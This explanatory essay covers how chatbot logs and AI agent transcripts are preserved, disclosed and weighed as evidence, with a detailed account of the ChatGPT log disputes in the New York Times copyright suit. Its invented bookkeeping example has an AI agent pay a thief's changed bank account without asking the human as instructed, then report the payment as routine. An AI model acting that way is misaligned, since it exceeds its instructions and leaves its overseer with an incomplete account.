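# AI Conversation Logs as Legal Evidence and Their Effect on Safety Oversight

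## What AI conversation logs contain and how they reach a court

An AI conversation log is the stored record of an exchange between a person and a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. It contains the user's messages, the model's replies and data such as times and account identifiers. An agent transcript is the equivalent record for an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by operating software. It contains the agent's instructions, the actions it took and the result of each one. Companies keep these records so that users can return to old chats and engineers can trace faults. Safety teams also rely on them to find harmful behaviour by users or models.

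Lawyers, police and government agencies increasingly want the logs that are used to oversee AI systems. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and an agent's transcript may be the only record of what it did with somebody's money. But once a log can decide a lawsuit, whoever holds it has a reason to consider legal risk when choosing what to record and when to delete it. How much this helps or distorts oversight depends on what the logs contain and how lawyers and investigators can legally obtain them.

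### Two records, field by field

The two records below are invented. They concern a bookkeeper at a plumbing firm. During the day she supervises an AI agent that pays the firm's bills, and in the evenings she uses a chatbot on her own phone. Providers differ in which of these fields they store.

| Field in the chatbot log | Contents |
|---|---|
| Account data | User number, email address, personal plan |
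| Connection data | Phone app, network address of the device |
| Times | 9 March, 21:14 to 21:31 |
| Hidden instructions | The provider's text on tone and on topics to refuse, which the user does not see |
| User's messages | At 21:14, a note that she is plotting a novel about a dishonest bookkeeper; at 21:26, a question about how long small payments to a fake supplier could go unnoticed |
| Reasoning text (the working that a model writes out before it answers) | The question belongs to the novel, so a general answer will do |
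| Model's replies | A plot outline, then a paragraph on how audits catch fake suppliers |
| Safety flag (a mark or score from an automated classifier) | "Fraud", 0.71; the classifier sends chats to a human reviewer at 0.80 |
| Deletion status | User pressed delete on 2 April; server copy due to go by 2 May |

| Field in the agent transcript | Contents |
|---|---|
| Account data | The firm's business account, with logins for its mailbox and bank |
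| Instructions | Pay invoices under $5,000 that match an order; ask the bookkeeper about anything unusual |
| Tool call, 12 March, 08:02 | Search of the mailbox for unpaid invoices |
| Result | A $4,800 invoice from a regular supplier, and an email giving new bank details |
| Reasoning text | The bank details have changed, but the email explains why, and the amount is under the limit |
| Tool call, 08:03 | Payment of $4,800 to the new account |
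| Result | Confirmation number from the bank |
| Message to the bookkeeper, 08:04 | One routine invoice paid |
| Safety flag | None |

A thief sent the email. Suppose the firm notices the missing money, suspects the bookkeeper and sues her. Her question about fake suppliers now looks like evidence that she planned the theft, while the agent transcript suggests that the email was forged and that the agent should have asked first. The outcome could depend on which record the court sees, and how much of it.

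### Who holds the copies

Several parties may hold a copy of the same conversation, and the copies differ. The bookkeeper's phone shows her the messages and replies, but the hidden instructions and the safety flag normally stay with the provider. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* draws on court cases in which the transcripts often came from users' own devices. Personal ChatGPT chats remain on OpenAI's servers until the user deletes them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic commit to erasing deleted chats within 30 days in most cases. OpenAI makes exceptions for accounts it has banned and for data it is legally required to keep, as happened during The New York Times's copyright suit against the company.

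Employers manage work accounts much as they manage staff email, and Anthropic gives some administrators tools for viewing chats and files. Both companies also offer zero data retention to selected business customers, but not to consumers. Under this arrangement, the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering, so the customer's own systems may hold the only copy.

When a model runs on the user's own computer, any log is stored there and not with a provider. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, installed three popular programs for running models offline (Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp) on clean Windows and Linux machines, then examined disk and memory for traces. The traces included plain-text prompt histories and detailed logs of model use. An employee who picks a local model because it sends nothing over the network may therefore still leave a readable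 record on the machine. That record will have no safety flags from a provider, and no outside company can confirm that it is authentic.

### Three legal routes to a log

Civil discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and data from the other and from third parties. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(1), the material must be relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court weighs the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the material would help to resolve the issues, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the 2015 revision that put these factors in their current place in the rule, notes that one side sometimes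 has vast amounts of information and the other very little, and says that the side with more should carry more of the burden. In a suit between a user and an AI company, the company will normally have more information.

In the plumbing case, the firm might demand every chat the bookkeeper has had in three years. Her chats about suppliers that spring are plainly relevant, unlike her questions about a medical test. With $4,800 at stake, a judge would probably refuse to have lawyers read thousands of pages to find a few lines. The judge could also issue a protective order to spare her embarrassment.

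Such limits do not always keep intimate chats private. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a teenager, identified in court papers as R.K.C., who sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction and mental health problems. Defence lawyers brought his ChatGPT conversations into the public record, including a question about what his father had meant by a remark on the settlement money. A plaintiff who claims psychological harm makes his own state of mind relevant, and chatbot logs contain a lot of evidence of it. One of R.K.C.'s lawyers said the logs did not affect how the case ended.

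The Fourth Amendment generally lets people refuse a phone search unless the police have a warrant. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told Waldvogel and De Vynck that most people consent anyway. A Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 cars let police look through his phone, where they found that he had asked ChatGPT in the early hours of the morning whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty. Police can also take a warrant to the provider, and some providers report users voluntarily. A chat is not confidential just because it concerns a legal matter. In United States v. Heppner, a federal judge rejected an executive's claim that attorney-client privilege protected his conversations with Claude.

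A regulator can demand records without suing anyone. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, can issue a civil investigative demand, which obliges a company to hand over documents or answer questions during an inquiry into unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that objects can petition the Commission to narrow or withdraw the demand, and the Commission has to go to court to enforce it. Authorities may use more than one legal route at a time. Waldvogel and De Vynck report that Florida officials have both sued OpenAI and opened a criminal investigation into it.

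### The duty to keep what exists

These routes are of little use if the log has been deleted. US law therefore requires a party to stop deleting relevant material once a lawsuit is under way or reasonably expected, even without a court order. Lawyers call this step a litigation hold. A court can go further by issuing a preservation order, an express command to keep specified data.

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. In *Zubulake v UBS Warburg LLC* (Scheindlin, 2003), a discrimination case, the employer had failed to preserve backup tapes that might have held key employees' emails. The judge held that the employer had a duty to keep the tapes and ordered it to pay for questioning certain witnesses. But she declined to give an adverse inference instruction, which would have told jurors that they could assume the missing evidence would have hurt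 the employer.

Courts disagreed for years about how much fault such an instruction required. Several federal appeals courts had accepted negligence in at least some circumstances, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*. The revised Rule 37(e), in effect since 1 December 2015, sets what *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement* (Allman, 2024) calls a single standard for electronic records. It applies only if a party should have kept the information for litigation, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The most severe sanctions require a finding that the party acted with intent to deprive its opponent of the information's use in the litigation. With that finding, the judge may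 presume that the lost material was unfavourable, give the jury an adverse inference instruction, or end the case against the party at fault.

The condition about replacement is important for AI logs because there are often two copies. If the bookkeeper deletes her chat after the firm has threatened to sue, it may still be replaceable from the provider's copy until 2 May. After that date, a court would have to decide why she deleted it. An AI company that carelessly let its routine 30-day deletion continue would face curative measures but no adverse inference. Rule 37(e) covers only information that once existed, so a company that never stored its agents' reasoning text has not lost anything under the rule when a litigant asks for it.

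A chat log can also prove that other evidence is missing. In a Michigan case that Waldvogel and De Vynck describe, a tire company sued a former salesman, whose lawyer volunteered a complete search of his devices. The search found that he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could retrieve an email he had deleted, even under a subpoena. The judge found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information, and awarded the company some of its legal fees.

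### From disclosure to admission

A party can obtain material under Rule 26 even if no jury will ever see it. To put a log before the jury, the party must satisfy the Federal Rules of Evidence, beginning with authentication. Rule 901(a) requires enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what its proponent claims it to be. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), which covers the May 2026 meeting of the committee that drafts changes to these rules, describes this as a low standard. The bookkeeper could meet it by testifying that the chat is hers, or an officer could by testifying that he read it on her phone. A provider can avoid sending a witness because Rule 902(13) accepts a qualified person's written certificate that an electronic system produced the record and produces accurate results. The certificate establishes where the record came from, but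 the opponent can still argue that its contents are unreliable.

An opponent may also object that a log is hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine an absent speaker. This rule usually doesn't keep out the user's own words, because a party's statement is not hearsay when the opponent offers it against that party. The firm can therefore use the bookkeeper's messages against her. If she offers her own message about the novel to prove that she was writing one, she needs an exception, perhaps the one for statements about a person's intentions at the time. When a non-party witness's testimony contradicts his earlier chat, courts have traditionally allowed the chat only to undermine his credibility, unless he made the earlier statement under oath. As of May 2025, an amendment on this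 point was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, pending final approvals (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025).

Hearsay rules are harder to apply to the model's words because they cover statements by persons. Furman thinks they probably don't apply to AI output, since the cure for hearsay is cross-examination and a model cannot be cross-examined. Often this makes no difference. A family that sues over advice a chatbot gave their son offers the reply to prove that the chatbot gave it, not that the advice was right. The difficulty arises when a party wants the court to accept the model's output as true. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in which no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Bellin would extend the definition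 of hearsay to AI statements and use the existing exceptions to separate good evidence from bad.

Safety flags can be on either side of this line, depending on what they are offered to prove. If the firm offers the score of 0.71 to show that the bookkeeper is a fraudster, it is asking the court to accept a machine's assessment of her as correct. A fraud victim might instead offer a similar score to show that the provider had a warning, which doesn't require the score to be correct.

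Proposed Rule 707 would take a different approach to machine opinions from Bellin's. It would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert and the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. According to the chronology in Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice opposed. The committee took public comments until February 2026. Some commenters thought there was not yet a problem to solve. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

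On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It revised the draft so that a party would ordinarily need an expert and would have to give notice, and it put off any decision until specialists in AI and law had commented. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. Federal judges thus have no rule written for the purpose. The May draft would have judges consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. If that became law, a company that wanted courts to trust its system's conclusions would have a reason to log more.

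### How a log can mislead

A log can pass all of these tests and still give a false picture. The firm's lawyer could show the jury a screenshot of the bookkeeper's 21:26 message. The screenshot would be authentic and would show her own statement about fake suppliers, but it would leave out the message about the novel from twelve minutes earlier. Federal Rule of Evidence 106 lets her require the rest of a statement to be included when fairness calls for it, but this helps only if the rest still exists. Hidden instructions can matter as much. A reply that looks reckless may result from instructions written by the business deploying the chatbot, and a screenshot will not include them.

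Omitting material from an agent transcript can be even more misleading, because each step depends on the one before. If a single result, the forged email, is removed, the record shows an agent sending $4,800 to an unknown account for no apparent reason. Even the complete reasoning text calls for some caution, because what the model wrote before it acted may not fully explain why it acted.

Someone could also alter a log deliberately. A text log is easier to forge than a video because changing a word in a plain-text file leaves no visible trace. The committee has a working draft of a Rule 901(c) that covers material fabricated by generative AI, including text. A challenger would first have to produce evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication, and the proponent would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee has held the draft back because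 so few cases have arisen. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge.

That figure includes only the fakes that somebody questioned. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, recounts a federal indictment in Texas that rested on fabricated audiovisual material from an informant. Nothing on the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught the fabrication, and nobody has established whether AI was involved. The committee's reporter has proposed a list of warning signs for judges, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, the absence of the original file and gaps in the chain of custody. Brinsa points out that most of these concern a file's history and context rather than how it looks or sounds. The provider's copy of a chat log is therefore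 a valuable check on a screenshot, which gives litigants another reason to want providers to keep it.

### How many cases, and what oversight needs

Few such logs have appeared in open court. In an August 2026 Washington Post article, Waldvogel and De Vynck searched public records and local news and found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years. The true number is certainly higher. Police and civil litigants do not have to present everything they obtain, so a log that leads to a guilty plea or a settlement may never appear in a filing. Local news also covers only the cases that reporters notice. OpenAI alone disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to government agencies and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

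Safety teams read far more logs than courts do, and for different purposes. OpenAI uses software to scan conversations and flag signs of danger for human reviewers, who report a user to the police if they find an imminent and credible risk to others. To do this, the company needs the text of a chat until the review ends, and perhaps not much longer.

Investigating an incident takes more data: to find out why the plumbing firm's agent paid a thief, an investigator needs the forged email, the instructions, the reasoning text and the order of the tool calls. A few hundred uneventful runs would help for comparison, but nobody would have thought them worth keeping at the time. To measure how often a classifier misses dangerous chats, a team has to sample chats the classifier did not flag, though the team can usually remove names first. Keeping a banned user from coming back requires account and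 connection data but very little conversation text.

Litigation, oversight and privacy call for different amounts of record-keeping. A litigant wants everything that bears on one dispute, with names attached, for as long as the dispute lasts. A safety team wants records of many users and many runs, often without names and mostly for shorter periods. Privacy law requires companies to limit their records through data minimisation, the duty to collect and keep only the personal data that a stated purpose requires. A company that decides mainly by legal risk might keep everything for fear of sanctions, or record as little as it can because no court can order it to produce a log it never made. Neither policy is based on what a safety team needs to see, so either would meet that need only by chance.

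## The New York Times case: preserving and producing ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. Other publishers brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles them together. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* lists the plaintiffs as the Times, the publishers of the New York Daily News and seven other papers, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang manages discovery, and District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, can review her orders.

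Part of the case is about training, for which the evidence is mostly in OpenAI's datasets, and the rest is about ChatGPT's output. The publishers allege that ChatGPT sometimes repeats their articles word for word, which both sides call regurgitation, and that it draws on their pages when it searches the web to answer a question. Only chat logs can show how often either happens in ordinary use. The logs may also bear on OpenAI's main defence, fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. One of the four fair use factors is the effect on the market for the original work, and the logs show what people use ChatGPT for.

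### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI preserve its logs. According to her later *Order* (Wang, 2025), she denied "wholesale preservation" at a conference on 22 January, but also asked OpenAI whether it could separate out the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. OpenAI's lawyers resisted what they called a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

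On 13 May she changed course and ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, from then on until she said otherwise. This applied even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it, as European law sometimes does. She seems to have acted because OpenAI had gone almost four months without saying whether it had taken any steps to set these chats aside, or would take any without a court order. The publishers had also filed a letter suggesting that OpenAI had deleted a large number of conversations. She did not find that the deleted chats contained the publishers' articles. Her question in January had suggested a narrower measure, and a firm answer to it might have spared users the broad order.

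OpenAI asked her to reconsider on 15 May, and she declined the next day, as Law360's *OpenAI* reported. In a longer brief on 23 May, OpenAI (2025) compared the demand to a dragnet and estimated that 0.006% of conversations might matter to the case. Stein let the order stand in late June.

The two sides then negotiated an end to the preservation order. Wang approved their agreement on 9 October 2025, and it released OpenAI from keeping newly deleted chats as of 26 September. For 136 days, therefore, the delete button had not worked as OpenAI had described. Chats that OpenAI had already set aside stayed in storage. In January 2026, according to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from permanently erasing temporary and deleted chats, and asked for a full account of what it had already destroyed.

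### Thirty days of searchable text

OpenAI stores recent logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then either deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. Compressed logs are smaller and cheaper to keep, but they must be retrieved and unpacked before anyone can search the text. In the invented plumbing case, the bookkeeper's 9 March chat would be easy to find until about 8 April. Finding it in May would take a small amount of engineering work, if OpenAI had kept it.

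This description of the tables comes from the sanctions motion that the publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026), filed on 9 July 2026. They say that early in the case they asked OpenAI to search each month's tables for their articles before compressing or deleting the tables. OpenAI replied in January 2025 that it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that referred to their content.

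In a sworn declaration that May, Vincent Monaco, the employee OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf, said the company would have to build a system to search for n-grams or near matches. An n-gram search cuts an article into overlapping strings of a fixed number of words, such as ten, and checks whether any of them appears in a conversation. Monaco said even a rough version of the system would take dedicated engineering time, though the public copy of the motion blacks out how much.

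The publishers say OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer chats on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued. They say it also deleted billions of consumer chats because users had either pressed delete or turned chat history off. Nearly all the logs from its API, which connects other companies' software to its models, were also gone. OpenAI told the publishers it did not have possession or control of the logs from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to large organisations.

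The publishers tend to treat compressing and deleting chats as one offence, but Rule 37(e) covers only lost data. Compressed chats still exist, and OpenAI later retrieved millions of them. According to the publishers, OpenAI has said that it cannot recover the chats it deleted.

Compressing old data is ordinary engineering, and OpenAI had reason to do it regardless of any lawsuit. But once compression had made the logs hard to search, the court could no longer order OpenAI to hand over only the conversations containing Times articles. It had to consider a random sample, in which nearly all the users would have no connection to the Times. In a monthly search, software would have scanned everyone's chats, but people outside the company would have seen very few of them.

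### The argument over 20 million conversations

The publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, according to OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. They later asked for 120 million. OpenAI proposed 20 million, and the publishers accepted this as a first step while reserving the right to seek more. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024. It left out temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise logs, as the law firm Anderson Kill noted.

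OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample, offering instead to search the 20 million logs itself and produce the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The publishers took the dispute to Wang on 15 October, and in early November she ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. On 13 November she refused to pause the order, and a few weeks later she refused to reconsider it. By then she had noticed that OpenAI had spent time and money de-identifying all 20 million logs. She wrote that OpenAI had either meant to produce them and changed its mind or never meant to produce them, and she thought neither explanation was good for the company.

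OpenAI based its case on relevance and privacy. In a letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the logs had nothing to do with the dispute. Ten days later, in a formal objection filed with Stein, OpenAI (2025) put the relevant share at between 0.001% and 0.006%. This table gives the percentages as numbers of conversations, which are easier to judge. Its last two rows come from expert searches that the parties carried out later.

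| Measure | Share of logs | Conversations in 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant logs, if over 99.99% are irrelevant | Under 0.01% | Under 2,000 |
| OpenAI's higher estimate of relevant logs | 0.006% | 1,200 |
| OpenAI's lower estimate of relevant logs | 0.001% | 200 |
| Word-for-word copying, OpenAI's expert | 0.00012% | 24 |
| Word-for-word copying, experts for the Times and the Daily News papers | 0.00011% | 22 |

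By OpenAI's figures, the publishers' lawyers would receive at least 19,998,000 irrelevant conversations and at most 2,000 relevant ones. Brodkin (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order*, quoted the company's point that each log was a complete conversation. Someone who asked about a news story and then about a divorce in the same chat would have both in the sample. In its updated objection of 10 December, OpenAI (2025) called the scale of the disclosure irreconcilable with proportionality and complained that Wang had called users' privacy concerns sincere and then minimised them. By then, the same logs were also due to go to a class of authors suing over their books.

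In a letter of 12 November, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy objection a pretext for withholding evidence.

Wang relied on the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order that limits who may see the logs and what they may do with them. The publishers say OpenAI holds tens of billions of logs, so the sample of 20 million would be at most 0.2% of the total. Wang also held that logs without any of the publishers' text could be relevant to fair use. As National Law Review explained, ChatGPT's answers to a broad range of questions could help show its effect on the market for news. A search for copied sentences would miss a user who reads ChatGPT's summary of the morning's news instead of visiting a newspaper's website.

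Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the rulings rejected OpenAI's proposal to run the search itself. OpenAI had cited a case about secretly recorded telephone calls, but Stein thought the privacy interest was weaker here because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI had kept them in the normal course of business. He also found no authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

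Stein's comparison with wiretaps is convincing for chats that users kept, but the voluntary disclosure argument applies poorly to users who had withdrawn their chats by deleting them. Because the sample excluded deleted chats, his ruling was easier to defend than the May 2025 order.

OpenAI's later use of the sample also supports Wang on relevance. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) relies on there being only 24 word-for-word matches in 20 million logs. That rate depends on the conversations without a match as well as those with one. If the publishers had received only the hits, as OpenAI proposed, nobody could have calculated the rate from what they held.

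OpenAI considered its own logs of non-infringing use irrelevant, but it had sought such logs from the Times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Push for Records on Times' Use of ChatGPT Tool* (2025) describes OpenAI and Microsoft's request for more than 80,000 logs from an AI tool that the Times uses internally. The companies said the logs would show people using OpenAI's models without infringing copyright. The Times replied that the logs were irrelevant to its claim.

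### Five million records in Concord v. Anthropic

Wang had a loose precedent for a large sample. In Concord v. Anthropic, a California case in which music publishers accuse Anthropic of copying song lyrics, the company had to produce five million records. OpenAI disputed the comparison in a letter of 14 November, saying Anthropic had itself offered the five million records without filtering them for relevance. The California judge therefore never had to decide whether handing over a whole sample was proportionate.

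Each Concord record is one prompt-output pair, whereas each log in the New York sample is a complete conversation. If the average conversation contained five exchanges, 20 million logs would hold 100 million pairs, 20 times the Concord figure rather than four times. A single pair also reveals less about a person than a long chat in which one worry leads to another.

Still, Concord shows that an AI company could accept unfiltered production on a large scale. Anthropic may have had good reasons to settle the point by agreement, but its offer then became part of the argument for producing ChatGPT users' conversations.

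### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions. It had used an AI tool to mask personal information and added extra layers of masking of its own. At a hearing a month later, Wang mentioned 15.4 million logs, which would mean an average of about 1,230 redactions per log. She called the redacted sample "unusable". OpenAI described its approach as "intentionally robust". It delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before fact discovery ended.

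Removing names is a particular problem in a case about newspapers because it can hide copied text. Suppose ChatGPT had repeated a 40-word sentence that named a mayor, a police chief and a street. Masking the two names and the address would break the sentence into short fragments, which a search for long matching passages might miss. The publishers say that even the January version masked many of their names and web domains, which made the logs harder to search. Some of this masking did not protect anyone's privacy, since a newspaper's web address is not private information about the user.

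But masking names may not hide who is speaking. If the bookkeeper's chat were in the sample and OpenAI removed her name and email address, her employer might still recognise a plumbing firm of a certain size whose bookkeeper writes novels. De-identification makes it harder to find a particular person in 20 million logs, but it does less to prevent a reader who already knows something about her from recognising her.

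The protective order and the conditions of access have to cover that gap. OpenAI says it gives the publishers access under controls designed to stop them copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. A conversation can still end up in a public filing. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's own September brief reproduces a real user's exchange from 26 September 2024 about when Hurricane Helene would make landfall. The question was harmless and nothing suggests that anyone could identify the user, but the user presumably didn't expect the exchange to appear in a copyright brief two years later.

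OpenAI had also replaced some of the logs that the agreed procedure selected. The publishers say it substituted more than a million, or 5%, because the originals had been deleted while the preservation order was in force. It substituted another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers' argument for sanctions rounds the total up to 10% of the sample and over two million logs, but their itemised figures add up to somewhat more than 1.7 million, or nearer 9%.

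The publishers are most concerned about conversations in which ChatGPT searches the web before answering. It fetches text from outside pages and uses it in the reply, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The publishers say the replacements left these conversations under-represented, but the extent is concealed in the public version of their motion.

### Another 88 million logs

While the parties argued over the sample, OpenAI already had two other large collections of chats from Project Giraffe, an internal effort to test whether its models repeated copyrighted text. According to the publishers, this work began in May 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and led to a filter that could block such output. By June 2023, the project had a set of 78 million ChatGPT conversations from which OpenAI had removed personal information. The other set held 10 million.

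The publishers learned more about these collections when they questioned Monaco in January 2026, and three days later they asked Wang to order OpenAI to produce them. OpenAI objected that the collections were incomplete, unrepresentative and drawn from the same pool of conversations as the sample. On 9 March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) notes that these dated from before OpenAI introduced the filter. The publishers had good reason to want them, because logs from after the filter can't show how often the model would have copied articles without it.

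In May, the publishers asked whether a dataset with a particular label was the 78 million logs that Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce. OpenAI said it was, and that the logs had been available since April 2025 on the machine where the publishers inspected training data. The publishers do not accept this as an honest explanation. If it is accurate, OpenAI spent months arguing that privacy prevented it from disclosing chats that it had already made available to them.

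Microsoft faced a similar demand. Ars Technica reported in January 2026 that the publishers had asked the court for 8.1 million logs from Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a form they could search remotely.

### The motion for sanctions

The July 2026 motion gives the publishers' account, and long passages of the public version are blacked out, including much of Monaco's testimony. The publishers mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the court it could not search its logs when it could. They point to Project Giraffe, to a search of API logs that OpenAI ran after the Times sued, and to a test that Wang ordered on logs kept beyond the usual 30 days. They say that when they questioned Monaco again in April 2026, he admitted that the company had been able to search conversations and already held more than 80 million without identifying details.

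They also accuse OpenAI of disobeying the preservation order, alleging that the company considered complying, decided it would be difficult and took no steps. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang also questioned OpenAI's compliance, referring to an ongoing issue about "how and whether my May 13 order was complied with".

The publishers want the court to do five things:

- bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs for any purpose;
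- find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have shown if OpenAI had produced them properly, "substantial and systematic" copying and use of their articles;
- stop OpenAI from arguing otherwise;
- tell the jury about these findings and that they are binding;
- make OpenAI pay the lawyers' and experts' fees that its conduct caused.

The publishers say OpenAI had the intent that Rule 37(e) requires for its harshest penalties, and they cite a 2025 appeals decision under which they need only show that this is more likely than not. They also invoke Rule 37(b), which allows courts to punish disobedience to a court order, and cite decisions applying it to mere negligence. If Wang or Stein accepts that reading, the May 2025 order, besides extending OpenAI's duty to keep chats, made careless deletion far riskier for the company than it would have been under the ordinary duty to preserve evidence.

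OpenAI answered on 14 August, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), arguing mainly that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine discovery practices. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the publishers wanted an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI also said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Microsoft, which the motion does not accuse of anything, also responded, saying it feared "spillover prejudice", according to MLex's *Microsoft says sanctioning OpenAI in US copyright suit would spur 'spillover prejudice'* (2026).

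The complaint about redactions is well supported, since Wang herself called the logs unusable. The accusation of lying about search is harder to assess. Searching 78 million conversations that engineers have already extracted and cleaned is a different task from searching tens of billions in compressed storage. OpenAI's statements might have been accurate about the whole archive but still given the court the wrong impression. A candid answer in January 2025 would have mentioned the smaller collections. Monaco's exact words would help settle this, but the public can't read them.

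The motion was still pending on 4 September 2026, and the publishers' brief of that date treated some of their claims against OpenAI as unripe until the court ruled on the motion. OpenAI's running account of the case listed rulings in its favour up to October and, as of 25 November, mentioned no decision on sanctions. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the requests for summary judgment were also undecided.

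### How much 24 matches can prove

A ban on using the sample would deprive OpenAI of one of its strongest pieces of evidence. Its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, and the longest passages that any search identified were 29 and 43 words. The publishers' experts reported rates as low or lower, down to 0.000002% for The Intercept. That would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so the figure presumably comes from a larger pool. The sample and the Project Giraffe collections together contain 108 million conversations. According to PPC Land, the parties' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations in them.

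If the 24 are among the 68, only 44 came from the 88 million earlier logs. That would be a lower rate than in the sample, even though OpenAI had no filter in place at the time of those conversations. The counts may come from different kinds of search, so they are weak evidence that the filter made no difference. But the logs that the publishers fought hardest to obtain do not seem to have greatly changed their case on copying. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026) reported that OpenAI puts the rate for the authors' books at no more than 0.00007% of logs.

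A low rate can still mean many copies. If the rate of 24 in 20 million held across the archive, every ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 matches. Chance also affects a count this small. If the sample was properly random, a result of 24 is compatible with a true average of about 15 to 36 per 20 million. A sample of five million, the Concord number, would have produced around six matches and a much less precise estimate. The 120 million logs that the publishers requested would have produced about 144 matches, with an uncertainty of roughly a sixth either way. There was a real statistical case for more logs, although it is weaker if the legal question is only whether copying is common or rare.

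The missing logs are a different problem because a larger sample doesn't correct for them. If the million or so deleted conversations had contained copied passages at ten times the usual rate, the count would have risen only from 24 to about 35. The deletions would have to be very unusual to change the overall picture of word-for-word copying. The publishers have a better argument about web searches. They say the sample is their main evidence on that subject and that the Project Giraffe collections contain none.

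Both sides also ran tests that didn't use private conversations. OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 replies. The publishers' experts deliberately tried to extract their articles, using over 250 million prompts and special model settings. By OpenAI's account, they recovered part of fewer than 2.6% of the works. Such tests show what a model can do under pressure. Wang's orders make sense only if it is important enough to know what the model did for its users, which the logs record, to justify the intrusion.

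### The users and the safety teams

ChatGPT's users had little say in the preservation order. At least two people tried to object to it in 2025. Wang rejected a 16 May filing by Jason Bramble, the president of a company, because a company cannot appear in federal court without a lawyer. Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user, asked to intervene in June, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Wang disagreed because the order only required a private company to keep some data for a lawsuit.

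That left OpenAI to speak for the users. It did so energetically, but it also had its own reasons to keep the logs from the publishers, which made its privacy arguments easy to dismiss. Rule 26 doesn't list the interests of outsiders among its proportionality factors, so users' privacy was weighed mainly as one of the burdens of production. In a dispute of this size, a court could appoint an independent lawyer to argue for users, which would cost little compared with the millions OpenAI says it spent.

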